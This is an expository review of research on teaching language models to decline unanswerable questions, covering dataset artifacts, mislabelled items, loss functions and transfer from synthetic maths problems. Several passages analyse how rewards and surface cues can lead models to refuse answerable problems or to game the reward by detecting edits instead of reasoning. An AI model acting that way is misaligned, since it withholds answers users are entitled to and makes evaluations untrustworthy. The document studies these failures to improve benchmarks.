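Competition problems usually state their quantities exactly, so a vague quantity stands out. One SUM edit replaces the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015} with "the set of some positive integers". A model trained on enough edits like this could learn to refuse problems containing "some" or "more than", even when the vague quantity doesn't affect the answer, just as the model in the invented example refused at "several".

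Other edits damage the text. Deleting the question can leave a stub like "How?", and a clock problem in SUM ends with "What is the previous angle?" although it mentions only one angle. A model can notice a missing or garbled question without doing any maths. These examples show that such traces occur in SUM, but not how common they are or whether models trained on SUM rely on them.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, compared pairs in which one passage set answers the question and the other doesn't. Their score is the share of pairs in which a method ranks the answerable side higher, so guessing gives 0.5. On three datasets where the question differs within a pair, a classifier that saw only the questions scored between 0.607 and 0.691, which shows that the questions contain weak cues to answerability.

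*Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can tell what their memory contains, found stronger traces. The researchers deleted some records using the memory system's own delete operation, and the questions about those records were worded differently from the others. A classifier trained on the wording alone predicted the labels with scores of 0.80 to 0.97. The study attributes this to templates specific to the model that generated the questions. A small language model that had not been trained on the questions did no better than chance on one of the sets, so the cue may matter only once a model trains on the data.

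### Different sources and different writers

Some datasets, such as SelfAware, take their answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier using only word counts could separate SelfAware's two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.94.

A subtler version of this problem may affect Tong and colleagues' training data. All their problems come from DeepScaleR, but a language model rewrote the unanswerable ones, while the answerable ones keep their original wording. The seven pairs they publish suggest that the rewriting changes the style. In one original, which is two short sentences long, Jayant describes a man as "his wife's father's son", and the solver must say how the two men are related. The edited version is more than twice as long and adds a family gathering and a curious cousin.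 Four of the seven edited problems contain a phrase such as "it is given that" or "based on this information", and none of the originals do.

Seven examples are too few to show that the whole dataset has this pattern, and the paper doesn't test whether the trained models use it. But the cue is plausible, and a developer could probably remove it by having the same model rewrite the answerable problems too.

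### Accidents of format

The clearest documented leak came from missing passages rather than the wording of the questions. SemEval-2026 Task 8 was a competition in which systems had to answer the last question in a conversation using passages supplied with it. In one part of the competition, 97 of the 507 evaluation questions were unanswerable, and all 97 came without passages. Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026), in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, noticed this and had their system reply "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing, which earned it a perfect score on all 97.

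Bondarenko and colleagues' system finished first of 26 with an overall score of 0.7827. The 97 questions made up 23% of the questions counted in this score, so the rule clearly helped. The system picks the best of several models' answers, and the team points out that it also did slightly better than any single model on the answerable questions (0.785 against 0.782).

The rule is correct, since a missing passage can't contain the answer, but it would be nearly useless in practice. As Chen and colleagues note, a semantic search system always returns its closest matches, even if none of them answers the question. Models also don't necessarily pick up this cue on their own. Without the rule, Qwen2.5-32B abstained on only 23.7% of the 97 questions, although its prompt included an example of declining when there were no passages.

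Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, tested what happens when training data have the same flaw. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to recognise unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0. One set of probes saw the unanswerable questions with their passages, and the other saw the same questions with the passages blanked out. On new questions with passages, the probes trained with real passages had an AUROC of 0.947 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.934 for Gemma-2-9B, while those trained with blank passages had 0.923 and 0.904. Blank passages reduced accuracy less than one might expect from such an obvious cue.

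The number of passages can reveal whether a question is answerable, even when every question comes with some. In IIRC, a dataset about incomplete information, Chen and colleagues could identify answerable questions with a score of 0.891 just by counting passages. They use the question "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" to show that different ways of removing an answer leave different traces. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his birth year.

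| Method | Result | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Only the passage naming the director is left | Fewer passages |
| Substitution | A passage about an award replaces the one with the birth year | The new passage has less to do with the question |
| Question swap | The passages stay the same, but the question asks where he was born | The wording of the question |

Substitution can leave a very strong trace. Chen and colleagues made their own substitutions in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. They counted how many of the question's important words appeared in each passage and took the lowest count in each set of passages. That number alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a score of 0.941.

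Length alone can also distinguish most unanswerable questions from answerable ones. RepLiQA is a dataset of questions about invented documents written by people. Zhang and colleagues gave a classifier only the number of words in each question and passage, and it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions) of 0.953, compared with 0.916 for their probe of Qwen and 0.868 for their probe of Gemma. Another classifier, given the questions without the passages, had an AUROC of 0.982.

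### What careful construction can achieve

The makers of these datasets can reply that small edits, bans on telltale words and filters remove the obvious cues, and in some cases good evidence supports them. Zhang and colleagues' simple text classifiers did little better than guessing on SQuAD 2.0, which uses hand-written near misses, with balanced accuracies between 0.506 and 0.543. Chen and colleagues found that counting shared words separated SQuAD's answerable questions from unrelated ones with a score of 0.993, but from the hand-written near misses with only 0.573.

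Kamiński and colleagues provide the best evidence in SUM's favour. They found that a word-count classifier scored an AUROC of only 0.24 on 568 problems in minimal pairs, each an original and its edited version. If words like "some" and "several" had reliably given the edits away, the classifier should have scored well above 0.5.

But 0.24 is so far below 0.5 that it needs its own explanation. Most likely, the classifier often trained on one version of a problem and then had to label the other. If it has learned that words like "blackboard" and "erased" go with "unanswerable", it will mislabel the original blackboard problem. This effect could hide weaker cues. A fairer test would put both versions of a problem in the training data or both in the test data.

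Pairs also protect against shortcuts only if the model is trained on both versions. In Shi and colleagues' training runs, edited problems replaced a share of the originals, so a model was probably trained on just one version of each. If so, it could not have learned by direct comparison that the blackboard problem is answerable when the list starts with 1.

Removing one cue can leave others in place. When Chen and colleagues added the same 20 passages to both sides of each HotpotQA pair, the score based on word overlap fell from 0.941 to 0.510. But the score of a classifier given the passages without the question fell only from 0.763 to 0.743, so it must have been using some other difference between the passages.

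Filters may miss stylistic traces of how a question was made. Tong and colleagues' filter for training data checks whether a problem has become unanswerable, but not whether its style gives that away. They screened for naturalness only when building their separate test set of 274 problems. *RefusalBench* asks its four models to judge how well an edit was carried out, but a model reading one item at a time would struggle to notice a phrase that is harmless on its own but too common across the dataset.

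### Problems with the wrong label

A problem may still have an answer after a fact is deleted, because the fact was redundant or a reader can infer it. The "unanswerable" label is then wrong even if the text looks natural, so this is a separate defect from a trace.

To measure how often this happens, two of SUM's makers reviewed 300 random samples from both o3-mini and GPT-4o, the other editor they considered. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits correct, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's, and chose o3-mini. GPT-4o's failures were mostly problems that still had an answer or were trivially broken.

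Even experts found these judgments hard. The two reviewers' Cohen's kappa was 0.519, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each reviewer approved about 77% of the samples, midway between the two editors' rates, they would have disagreed on about one sample in six. Shi and colleagues limited SUM's test set to 246 problems that people had verified, so the test labels should be more reliable than the training labels.

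Tong and colleagues compared their filter with human labels on 556 problems. It was right 93.0% of the time, and 94.4% of the problems it accepted as unanswerable really were. How many of the 120,000 training problems still have an answer depends on what share of the edited problems were unanswerable before filtering. The reported rates suggest that this share was about half among the 556. If it was the same for the training problems, about 6,700 of the 120,000 would still have an answer, but if it was 90%, fewer than 1,000 would.

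A human expert approved 93.1% of a sample from one version of *RefusalBench* and 88.3% of a sample from the other. All four models had to approve each edit, but Amazon's Nova Pro approved at least 99% of the edits from every model, so the stricter models did most of the filtering.

Labels on the answerable side can be wrong too. In the East India Company example, the passage reads that the company "gained a foothold in India in 1611", and the benchmark accepts 1611 as the year the company took control. A model that distinguishes a foothold from control might decline to answer, and would be marked down for a needless refusal.

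Wrong labels can teach a model to refuse problems it could have got right. Shi and colleagues give 1 point for correctly answering an answerable problem, 1 for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. If a solvable problem is labelled unanswerable, the model gets 0 for solving it and 1 for refusing.

If the edits leave no trace, the model can't distinguish the solvable problems with wrong labels from other solvable problems, so the main effect is probably some extra caution. If they do leave a trace, wrong labels reward the shortcut more than the real skill. Suppose 870 of 1,000 edited problems are unanswerable and the other 130 can still be solved. A model that refuses the 870 and solves the 130 scores 870 points, while one that refuses whenever it detects an edit scores all 1,000. The incentive is greatest for strong models, because they would otherwise lose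 more points by solving mislabelled problems.

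## What happened when models trained on SQuAD 2.0 met other unanswerable questions?

The first thorough tests of whether abstention training carries over to new kinds of question came from reading comprehension, between 2018 and 2024. Researchers trained models on the hand-written near misses of SQuAD 2.0, then tested them on questions that were unanswerable in other ways. Most of the models were BERT and the closely related RoBERTa and SpanBERT, which are small (the base version of BERT has 110 million parameters). Given a question and a passage, they can only select a stretch of the passage as the answer or select nothing, which counts as abstaining. The sizes of the effects may not carry over to larger models, but the experiments are fairly easy to interpret because each model's abstention training data is known.

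### How hard the hand-written questions were

SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD 1.1, an older dataset in which the passage answers every question. *Know What You Don't Know*, by Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang, describes how workers wrote the new questions. They saw a Wikipedia paragraph with its existing answerable questions and wrote up to five more that the paragraph did not answer. Each new question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but a careless reader might answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

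The treaty question asks for something the paragraph leaves out, which is the less common type. In a sample of 100 questions labeled unanswerable, 24 were roughly like this. Another 65 conflicted with the paragraph, for instance because the worker had swapped a date or used an antonym. Four set a condition that nothing in the paragraph met, and seven were actually answerable.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang compared the hand-written unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 with two kinds generated by a program. For one kind, the program paired a question with a different paragraph from the same article, chosen for the words it shared with the question. For the other, it followed rules to replace names and numbers with similar ones and other words with their antonyms. They trained and tested three models on each kind, mixed with answerable questions. They scored the models by F1, which here measures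 how much the words of a model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. The best model scored 89.6 with the rule-based questions, 83.0 with the mismatched paragraphs and 67.6 with the hand-written questions. The rules make just a few types of change, so a model can probably learn to spot them.

Later models did much better. Asai and Choi found that a strong system of the time classified SQuAD 2.0 questions as answerable or unanswerable with 94.1% accuracy. A BERT classifier that saw only the questions reached 63.0%, where guessing gives 50%, so the wording contains cues, but they are much too weak to explain the full system's score. On Google queries, the full system reached only 82.5%, about ten points above the question-only classifier on the same queries. Asai and Choi point out that SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions are clearly unanswerable by design, whereas a document may partly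 answer a real query.

Negation is one of the cues in the wording. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) found that 85% of questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" in SQuAD 2.0's training set were unanswerable, although only a third of all its questions are. In four other datasets, the shares ranged from 6% to 48%.

Sen and Saffari then negated every test question, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader". A BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 almost never gave the original answer to the negated question, while models trained on the other datasets usually or often did. Sen and Saffari attribute this difference to the annotation artifact rather than to an understanding of negation. Their test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a model that understood the negated question would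 sensibly abstain, and so would a model that abstained whenever it saw "n't".

### Simple questions about events

Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don’t Know?*, tested a SQuAD 2.0 model on questions that should have been easier. They took single sentences from a collection of texts with labelled events, and asked where or when the event happened. The resulting test set, ACE-whQA, has 238 answerable questions and two kinds of unanswerable one:

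- In 250 "competitive" questions, the sentence contains something of the right type that isn't the answer. An example is "She went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election", with the question "Where is the loss?"
- In 246 "non-competitive" questions, the sentence contains nothing of the right type. An example is "He was arrested for his crimes", with the question "When was the arrest?"

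On unanswerable questions, a model scores 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else, so its average F1 is its refusal rate. BERT-large, trained on SQuAD 2.0, abstained on 78.4% of SQuAD 2.0's own unanswerable questions, but on only 20.8% of the competitive questions and 28.5% of the non-competitive ones. For the non-competitive questions, the sentence contained nothing that could pass for an answer, yet the model usually selected some of its words.

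The way SQuAD 2.0 was built may explain this. Its workers always made sure the paragraph contained a plausible answer, so the model had little practice with passages that contained no candidate. Most of its unanswerable questions also clash with the passage, but nothing in "He was arrested for his crimes" clashes with a question about when he was arrested. A model that had learned to look for clashes would find none and give an answer.

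Another experiment by Sulem and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained BERT on MultiNLI, the inference dataset, before training it on SQuAD 2.0. One version learned all three labels, including "neutral" for hypotheses that the premise neither entails nor contradicts, while another learned only to separate contradictions from everything else.

| Test questions | SQuAD 2.0 only | Three labels first | Two labels first |
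|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable (refusal rate) | 78.4% | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Competitive (refusal rate) | 20.8% | 46.4% | 26.0% |
| Non-competitive (refusal rate) | 28.5% | 75.6% | 47.2% |
| Event questions with answers (F1) | 62.4 | 71.7 | 78.1 |

Learning to spot contradictions was enough to help on SQuAD 2.0, but the event questions improved most when the model had also learned what it looks like for a text to leave something open. The model did not achieve this by refusing everything, since its score on answerable event questions rose too. (That rise may be smaller than it looks, because the slides by Sulem and colleagues give the starting score as 68.8.)

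The size of the drop depends heavily on the model. Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, repeated the test with three smaller models and averaged five training runs for each:

| Model | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | Non-competitive | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.1% | 52.3% | 38.7% |
| RoBERTa | 81.2% | 77.1% | 57.8% |
| SpanBERT | 76.0% | 53.1% | 24.2% |

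RoBERTa abstained almost as often on the non-competitive questions as on SQuAD 2.0's own. It has the same basic design as BERT but more pre-training, so general language ability seems to make up for some of what models don't learn from SQuAD 2.0. All three models still did much worse on the competitive questions, so the general problem was real, but Sulem and colleagues' 28.5% looks unusually bad beside these figures.

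### A better reader with a bad habit

Training on SQuAD 2.0 also changes how models handle answerable questions. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on SQuAD 2.0 with the same models trained on SQuAD 1.1, which has no unanswerable questions. They added a decoy sentence to each passage. For the question "What is the name of the water body that is found to the east?", the answer was the Colorado River, and the decoy named a water body "found to the west".

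At first, SQuAD 2.0 seemed to have made the models worse. But many of their errors were refusals, so Tran and colleagues tested them again without the option of abstaining. These are the F1 scores on answerable questions with a decoy:

| Model | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
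| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

The decoy made models trained on SQuAD 1.1 switch from a right answer to a wrong one on 25% to 29% of the questions. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so on only 8% to 11%, but they switched from a right answer to abstaining on another 15% to 21%. They had apparently learned to detect that the decoy didn't fit the question, but they then abstained instead of answering from the sentence that did.

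Some of this benefit carried over when Tran and colleagues repeated the test on five other datasets, again without letting the models abstain. Without decoys, training on SQuAD 2.0 did not raise the average score (53.7, against 54.5 for SQuAD 1.1). With decoys, the SQuAD 2.0 models scored 3 to 5 points higher on four datasets, including Natural Questions, and about 3 points lower on HotpotQA. The gain is probably real but narrow. All these questions had answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would abstain on the right questions.

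Tran and colleagues suspected that the models had learned a simple rule: find the sentence most like the question and abstain if the two conflict. To exploit this rule, they made a decoy sentence by turning the question into a statement with a wrong answer and inserting "not". For example, one passage explains that discussions of computation try to be independent of the choice of encoding. The question is which choice is typically left independent, and the decoy is "base64 choice is typically left not independent". The decoy doesn't change the right answer, "encoding", which is still in the passage.

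The three models' scores fell from between 78 and 87 to between 21 and 29. On 38% to 45% of the questions, the models switched from the right answer to abstaining. Abstaining when a question clashes with a related sentence works well on SQuAD 2.0, where usually only one sentence relates to the question, but it fails when another sentence contains the answer.

Tran and colleagues judged only 43 of 100 of these decoys to be both fluent and meaningful, so part of the drop may come from odd language. But a later experiment by Tran and Kretchmar supports the earlier team's explanation. They inserted a sentence giving a second, made-up answer for about a fifth of the answerable training questions, and counted both answers as correct. A model trained this way can't assume that only one sentence matters. The "not" decoys lowered its average score from 78.4 to 62.0, compared with a drop from 83.3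 to 29.7 for ordinary SQuAD 2.0 models.

### Questions matched with the wrong passage

Hand-written questions are expensive, and they differ from the way unanswerable questions arise in a search engine, where a sensible question meets a page that doesn't answer it. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *AGent*, automated something closer to this. Their method leaves the question alone and changes the passage:

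1. A program pairs each SQuAD question with the ten other passages that best match its words. This produced 975,520 pairs.
2. Six models, trained on a sample of these pairs and on answerable questions, try the rest. The program keeps a pair if at least two of the models give an answer, which leaves 89,432 hard cases.
3. A scoring rule, tuned on 200 hand-labelled examples, uses the models' confidence to remove pairs that may have an answer. This leaves 50,404.

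In one example, the question "What is the atomic number for oxygen?" is paired with a passage about the chemist John Dalton that gives only oxygen's atomic mass. Three experts reviewed 100 of the resulting questions and found that 6% were answerable, about the same error rate as in SQuAD 2.0. Tran and colleagues also applied the method to HotpotQA.

They then trained six models (base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT) on each dataset. The table gives average refusal rates for unanswerable questions and F1 scores for answerable ones.

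| Test questions | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD AGent | Trained on HotpotQA AGent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 79.2% | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| SQuAD AGent, unanswerable | 49.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |
| HotpotQA, unanswerable | 86.3% | 90.0% | 99.7% |
| HotpotQA, answerable | 51.1 | 63.3 | 77.8 |
| Natural Questions, unanswerable | 60.6% | 78.7% | 94.2% |
| Natural Questions, answerable | 44.3 | 41.1 | 24.1 |

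(The 94.2% is the average of the six models' separate results. The paper's summary table has 84.2%, apparently a misprint.)

Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did badly on the unanswerable questions in SQuAD AGent, and vice versa. The two datasets had the same answerable questions about the same Wikipedia articles, and differed mainly in how their unanswerable questions were made. This suggests that neither kind of training taught models a general ability to tell whether a passage answers a question.

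Part of the drop for SQuAD 2.0 models may come from who wrote the questions. In SQuAD 2.0, one round of workers wrote the answerable questions and a later round wrote nearly all the unanswerable ones. AGent's unanswerable questions come from the first round, so they would mislead a model that had learned to associate the first round's style with answerable questions. The question-only classifier's 63.0% implies that such a cue exists but is fairly weak, so it probably explains only some of the drop. AGent's questions are also hard because they were selected for having fooled at least two models.

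Models trained on SQuAD AGent seem to do better on HotpotQA than models trained on SQuAD 2.0, both at refusing unanswerable questions and at answering the rest. But HotpotQA's makers found the passages for its unanswerable questions with the same kind of word matching that AGent uses. The improvement therefore shows transfer to a new dataset, but not to a new way of making unanswerable questions.

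### The evidence from real search queries

The Google queries in Natural Questions provide rare direct evidence about transfer from synthetic to natural questions. When models trained on SQuAD AGent instead of SQuAD 2.0, their refusal rate on unanswerable queries rose by 18 points, while their F1 score on answerable ones fell by 3. If half of 1,000 queries were unanswerable, that would mean about 90 more correct refusals and a loss equivalent to about 16 correct answers. The gain makes sense because many of the unanswerable queries, like Asai and Choi's example about a DVD release, are sound questions paired with a page that lacks the answer, which is the situation AGent imitates.

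The models may have become more likely to refuse questions in general. After training on SQuAD AGent, five of the six refused more of the unanswerable queries and did worse on the answerable ones. The sixth, the large version of RoBERTa, refused less and answered slightly better. A general shift in how often each model refuses would produce this pattern. The F1 scores may also hide some refusals of answerable questions, because refusing a question the model would have got wrong doesn't lower its score. The most extreme case was training on HotpotQA AGent, after which models refused 94.2% of the unanswerable queries but scored only 24.1 on the answerable ones.

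Tran and colleagues blame much of the lower score on the test. For an answerable query, the model saw only the paragraph that annotators had marked as containing the answer, and a paragraph can be hard to understand without the rest of its page. For the query "who dies in the lost city of z?", the paragraph describes several characters' fates but never says that it is about *The Lost City of Z*, so refusing is reasonable. Tran and colleagues examined 100 answerable queries that a SQuAD 2.0 model had refused and 100 that a SQuAD AGent model had refused. They attributed most of the refusals in each group to missing context, which makes those refusals defensible. The shares are 65% and 76% in the paper's text, but 54% and 63% in its table.

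Their other explanation is that real users make typing errors, as in "when did gim me gim me start?", a query about the sitcom *Gimme Gimme Gimme*. Such errors accounted for only a few of the refusals, so Tran and colleagues tested this explanation separately by misspelling up to four words in SQuAD questions. The misspellings lowered the score of a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD AGent from 88.6 to 34.5, and that of one trained on SQuAD 2.0 from 86.1 to 56.8.

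They leave the reason open, but a shortcut would explain it. AGent pairs its unanswerable questions with passages about something else, which often lack some of the question's key words. A model could learn to refuse when those words are missing. It would then refuse a question with a typo, such as "What Souh African law…", because the passage contains "South" but not "Souh".

A more serious flaw in the comparison is that answerable queries came with a single paragraph, while unanswerable ones came with the first 800 tokens (words or parts of words) of a Wikipedia page. A model that refused whenever the text was long would do very well. Nothing shows that the models did this, but the experiment can't rule it out, and the flaw affects the refusal rates that make AGent look good. A fairer test would give both kinds of query the same kind of text.

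### A loss function that helped in one direction

Tran and Kretchmar thought that the standard way of training these models might itself be part of the problem. The model gives every token *k* in its input a score *s*<sub>k</sub> for being the start of the answer, and another score *e*<sub>k</sub> for being the end. Training turns the start scores into probabilities:

*p*<sub>k</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(*s*<sub>i</sub>)

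The loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is −log *p*<sub>k</sub> for the correct token. The end scores work the same way. If a question is unanswerable, the "correct" token is a special marker at the beginning of the input, so the model learns to treat "no answer" as one more position it can choose. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the scores can be used to compare candidates but not to judge whether the best one is any good.

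The new loss has two parts. The first keeps the formula above but has no special position for "no answer". When a question is unanswerable, each of the *n* tokens gets an equal target of 1/*n*. The second part treats every token separately. It converts the token's score into a probability, σ(*s*<sub>k</sub>) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*<sub>k</sub>)), and adds −log(1 − σ(*s*<sub>k</sub>)) to the loss if the answer doesn't start there. A wrong token with a score of 2 adds about 2.13, while one with a score of −2 adds about 0.13. Every token is wrong for an unanswerable question, so training pushes all the scores below zero. The model abstains if the highest combined start and end score, *s*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>j</sub>, is negative.

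The total loss is twice the first part plus the second. Tran and Kretchmar show that the parts don't cancel. On an unanswerable question, the first part can push a score up with a strength of at most 2/*n*, or about 0.005 for a 384-token input, while the second pushes any score of zero or more down with a strength of at least 0.5.

They tested the loss alone and in combination with the made-up second answers. The results are averages for BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT:

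| Training and test questions | Standard loss | New loss | New loss and second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on SQuAD 2.0** | | | |
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 76.1% | 79.7% | 81.1% |
| SQuAD AGent, unanswerable | 47.3% | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| SQuAD, answerable (F1) | 83.3 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| **Trained on SQuAD AGent** | | | |
| SQuAD AGent, unanswerable | 78.8% | – | 85.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 27.4% | – | 34.1% |
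| SQuAD, answerable (F1) | 86.2 | – | 83.2 |

The new loss alone raised SQuAD 2.0 models' refusal rate on AGent questions by 14.4 points. (The paper's text gives 18.4, which is the gain for the full method.) Some of this increase came from the models refusing more often overall, since their score on answerable questions fell. But on ACE-whQA, the full method raised the average refusal rate from 60.8% to 78.3% on non-competitive questions and from 40.2% to 54.4% on competitive ones, while the score on answerable questions barely changed (66.5 to 66.3). On that dataset, at least, the models seem to have become better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

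The standard loss also made transfer worse as training went on. Over three passes through SQuAD 2.0, RoBERTa got better at that dataset's unanswerable questions and worse at AGent's. We would expect this if the model were learning habits that work only on SQuAD 2.0. With the new method, the gap between the two datasets stayed stable.

With the full method, models trained on SQuAD AGent refused 6.7 points more of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, but also 6.5 points more of AGent's own, so the gap between the two refusal rates stayed at about 51 points. For models trained on SQuAD 2.0, the method shrank the gap from about 29 points to 15.

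The asymmetry probably comes from what a model has to notice in each dataset. To reject a typical SQuAD 2.0 question, a model has to catch one wrong detail in an otherwise good match. A model that can do this may already be able to see that an AGent passage doesn't fit, and the new loss may help because it requires the best candidate to be good enough by itself. Many AGent questions probably need only a rougher check of whether the passage covers the question, although some, like the one about oxygen, need more care. A model trained on them has less reason to learn to catch a single wrong detail, and changing the loss can't teach a distinction that the training examples rarely required. Neither *AGent* nor Tran and Kretchmar's study reports a model trained on both kinds of question. Such a model might do well on both by learning two separate habits, so a fair test would need a third kind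 of unanswerable question.

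## Do gains from synthetic maths problems carry over to other questions?

The small reading-comprehension models mostly failed on unanswerable questions made differently from those they had trained on. A later experiment with larger language models seems to show much better transfer. Shi and colleagues trained models on SUM, their set of competition problems altered to be unanswerable. One model's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions rose from 1% to 94%, although this training contained only maths.

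### The experiment

Shi and colleagues used reinforcement finetuning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer and assigns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make rewarded answers more likely. Developers use it to improve reasoning, and they usually reward only correct answers, which seems to discourage models from giving up. Before ordinary reinforcement finetuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a sample from UMWP, a collection of simple word problems that people have labelled. Afterwards it refused 8%. Shi and colleagues call this side effect the "hallucination tax".

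To counter it, they replaced 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of their 40,007 training problems with SUM problems. They trained four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on each mix and on the unchanged set. The table gives percentages for the 10% mix. Each cell shows the result of ordinary finetuning first, then the result with SUM.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
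|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal rate on unanswerable questions** | | | | |
| UMWP (word problems) | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| SelfAware (factual) | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| SUM (competition maths) | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| **Accuracy on answerable questions** | | | | |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
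| OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
| Minerva (university level) | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

The three larger models learned to refuse most of the unanswerable questions and lost at most 5 points of accuracy on the answerable sets other than AMC 2023. The 1.5B model barely learned to refuse maths problems from this mix, but with 30% SUM its average refusal rate across the three unanswerable sets rose to about 90%. Larger shares of SUM also reduced accuracy more. At 50%, average accuracy on the answerable sets fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

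Shi and colleagues conclude that the models "are not simply learning surface-level heuristics". They believe the models use reasoning to work out whether a question can be answered and where their own knowledge ends. Their main evidence is the rise on SelfAware, because its questions are entirely outside maths.

### A test that a maths-only model would pass

Shi and colleagues used only the 1,032 unanswerable questions in SelfAware, such as "where are all aliens located?", and left out its answerable ones. Their five answerable test sets contain only maths problems and some competition physics. A model that refused every question outside those subjects would have scored 100% on SelfAware without lowering its score on the other tests. No test in the experiment would have shown that such a model also refused easy factual questions, such as what the capital of France is.

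Nothing in the training discouraged such behaviour. The models never saw a factual question during finetuning, so they could not learn from the reward which factual questions to answer. Every training problem was followed by the sentence inviting them to reply "I don't know".

The 1.5B model's results suggest that this worry is justified. After training with 10% SUM, it refused only 1% of SUM's unanswerable problems and 4% of UMWP's, so it had evidently not learned to act on missing information in maths. Yet its refusal rate on SelfAware more than doubled, from 16% to 35%. Something else must have caused that increase. Perhaps the model, which specialises in maths, became more likely to give up on unfamiliar questions. Both 7B models also refused more of SelfAware than of SUM's test set. We would usually expect a skill to weaken in a new domain, although SelfAware's questions may just be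 easier to recognise as unanswerable.

SelfAware also can't support the claim about models knowing their own limits, because its labels are the same whatever a particular model knows.

The UMWP result is much better evidence. UMWP's problems resemble those in GSM8K, which all have answers. After SUM training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of the UMWP problems and still solved 88% of GSM8K, so it can't have refused more than 12% of GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the UMWP problems and, by the same reasoning, at most 15% of GSM8K. Llama refused 79% and at most 21%. A general habit of refusing can't produce a gap this large between two sets of simple word problems.

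This shows that the training carried over to easier problems from a different source. It doesn't show that the training carries over to questions that are unanswerable for a different reason. Kamiński and colleagues group SUM with UMWP, as questions with missing information, and put SelfAware in a separate group, for facts that nobody can know. Shi and colleagues also modelled SUM's five kinds of edit on the ones in UMWP. If a model can spot the edits in SUM from vague quantities or missing questions, it may be able to spot many of UMWP's unanswerable problems the same way.

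GSM8K is also an imperfect comparison. It is only one of the four existing collections of word problems that UMWP draws on, so a model could tell some of UMWP's problems from GSM8K's by style. UMWP's own answerable problems would make a fairer comparison. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* uses 300 answerable and 300 unanswerable problems from UMWP, and 284 of each from SUM's test set, to evaluate methods that require no training. Running the SUM-trained models on the answerable halves of these sets would have given their false refusal rates.

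### What the reward pays for

Shi and colleagues give a reward of 1 for solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. They don't analyse which strategies this favours, but we can work it out from the rule.

Let *u* be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, given the cues the model has noticed, and let *c* be the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Refusing earns *u* points on average, and answering earns (1 − *u*)*c*. Refusing therefore pays when

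*u* > (1 − *u*)*c*, or equivalently *u* / (1 − *u*) > *c*.

The left side of the second inequality is the odds that the problem is unanswerable. With 10% SUM, these odds are 1 to 9 without any cue. A cue multiplies them by its likelihood ratio *L*, which is how many times more common the cue is in unanswerable problems than in answerable ones. So refusing is the better choice when *L* > 9*c*. If the model would solve half of the answerable problems of this kind, any cue with a ratio above 4.5 is enough.

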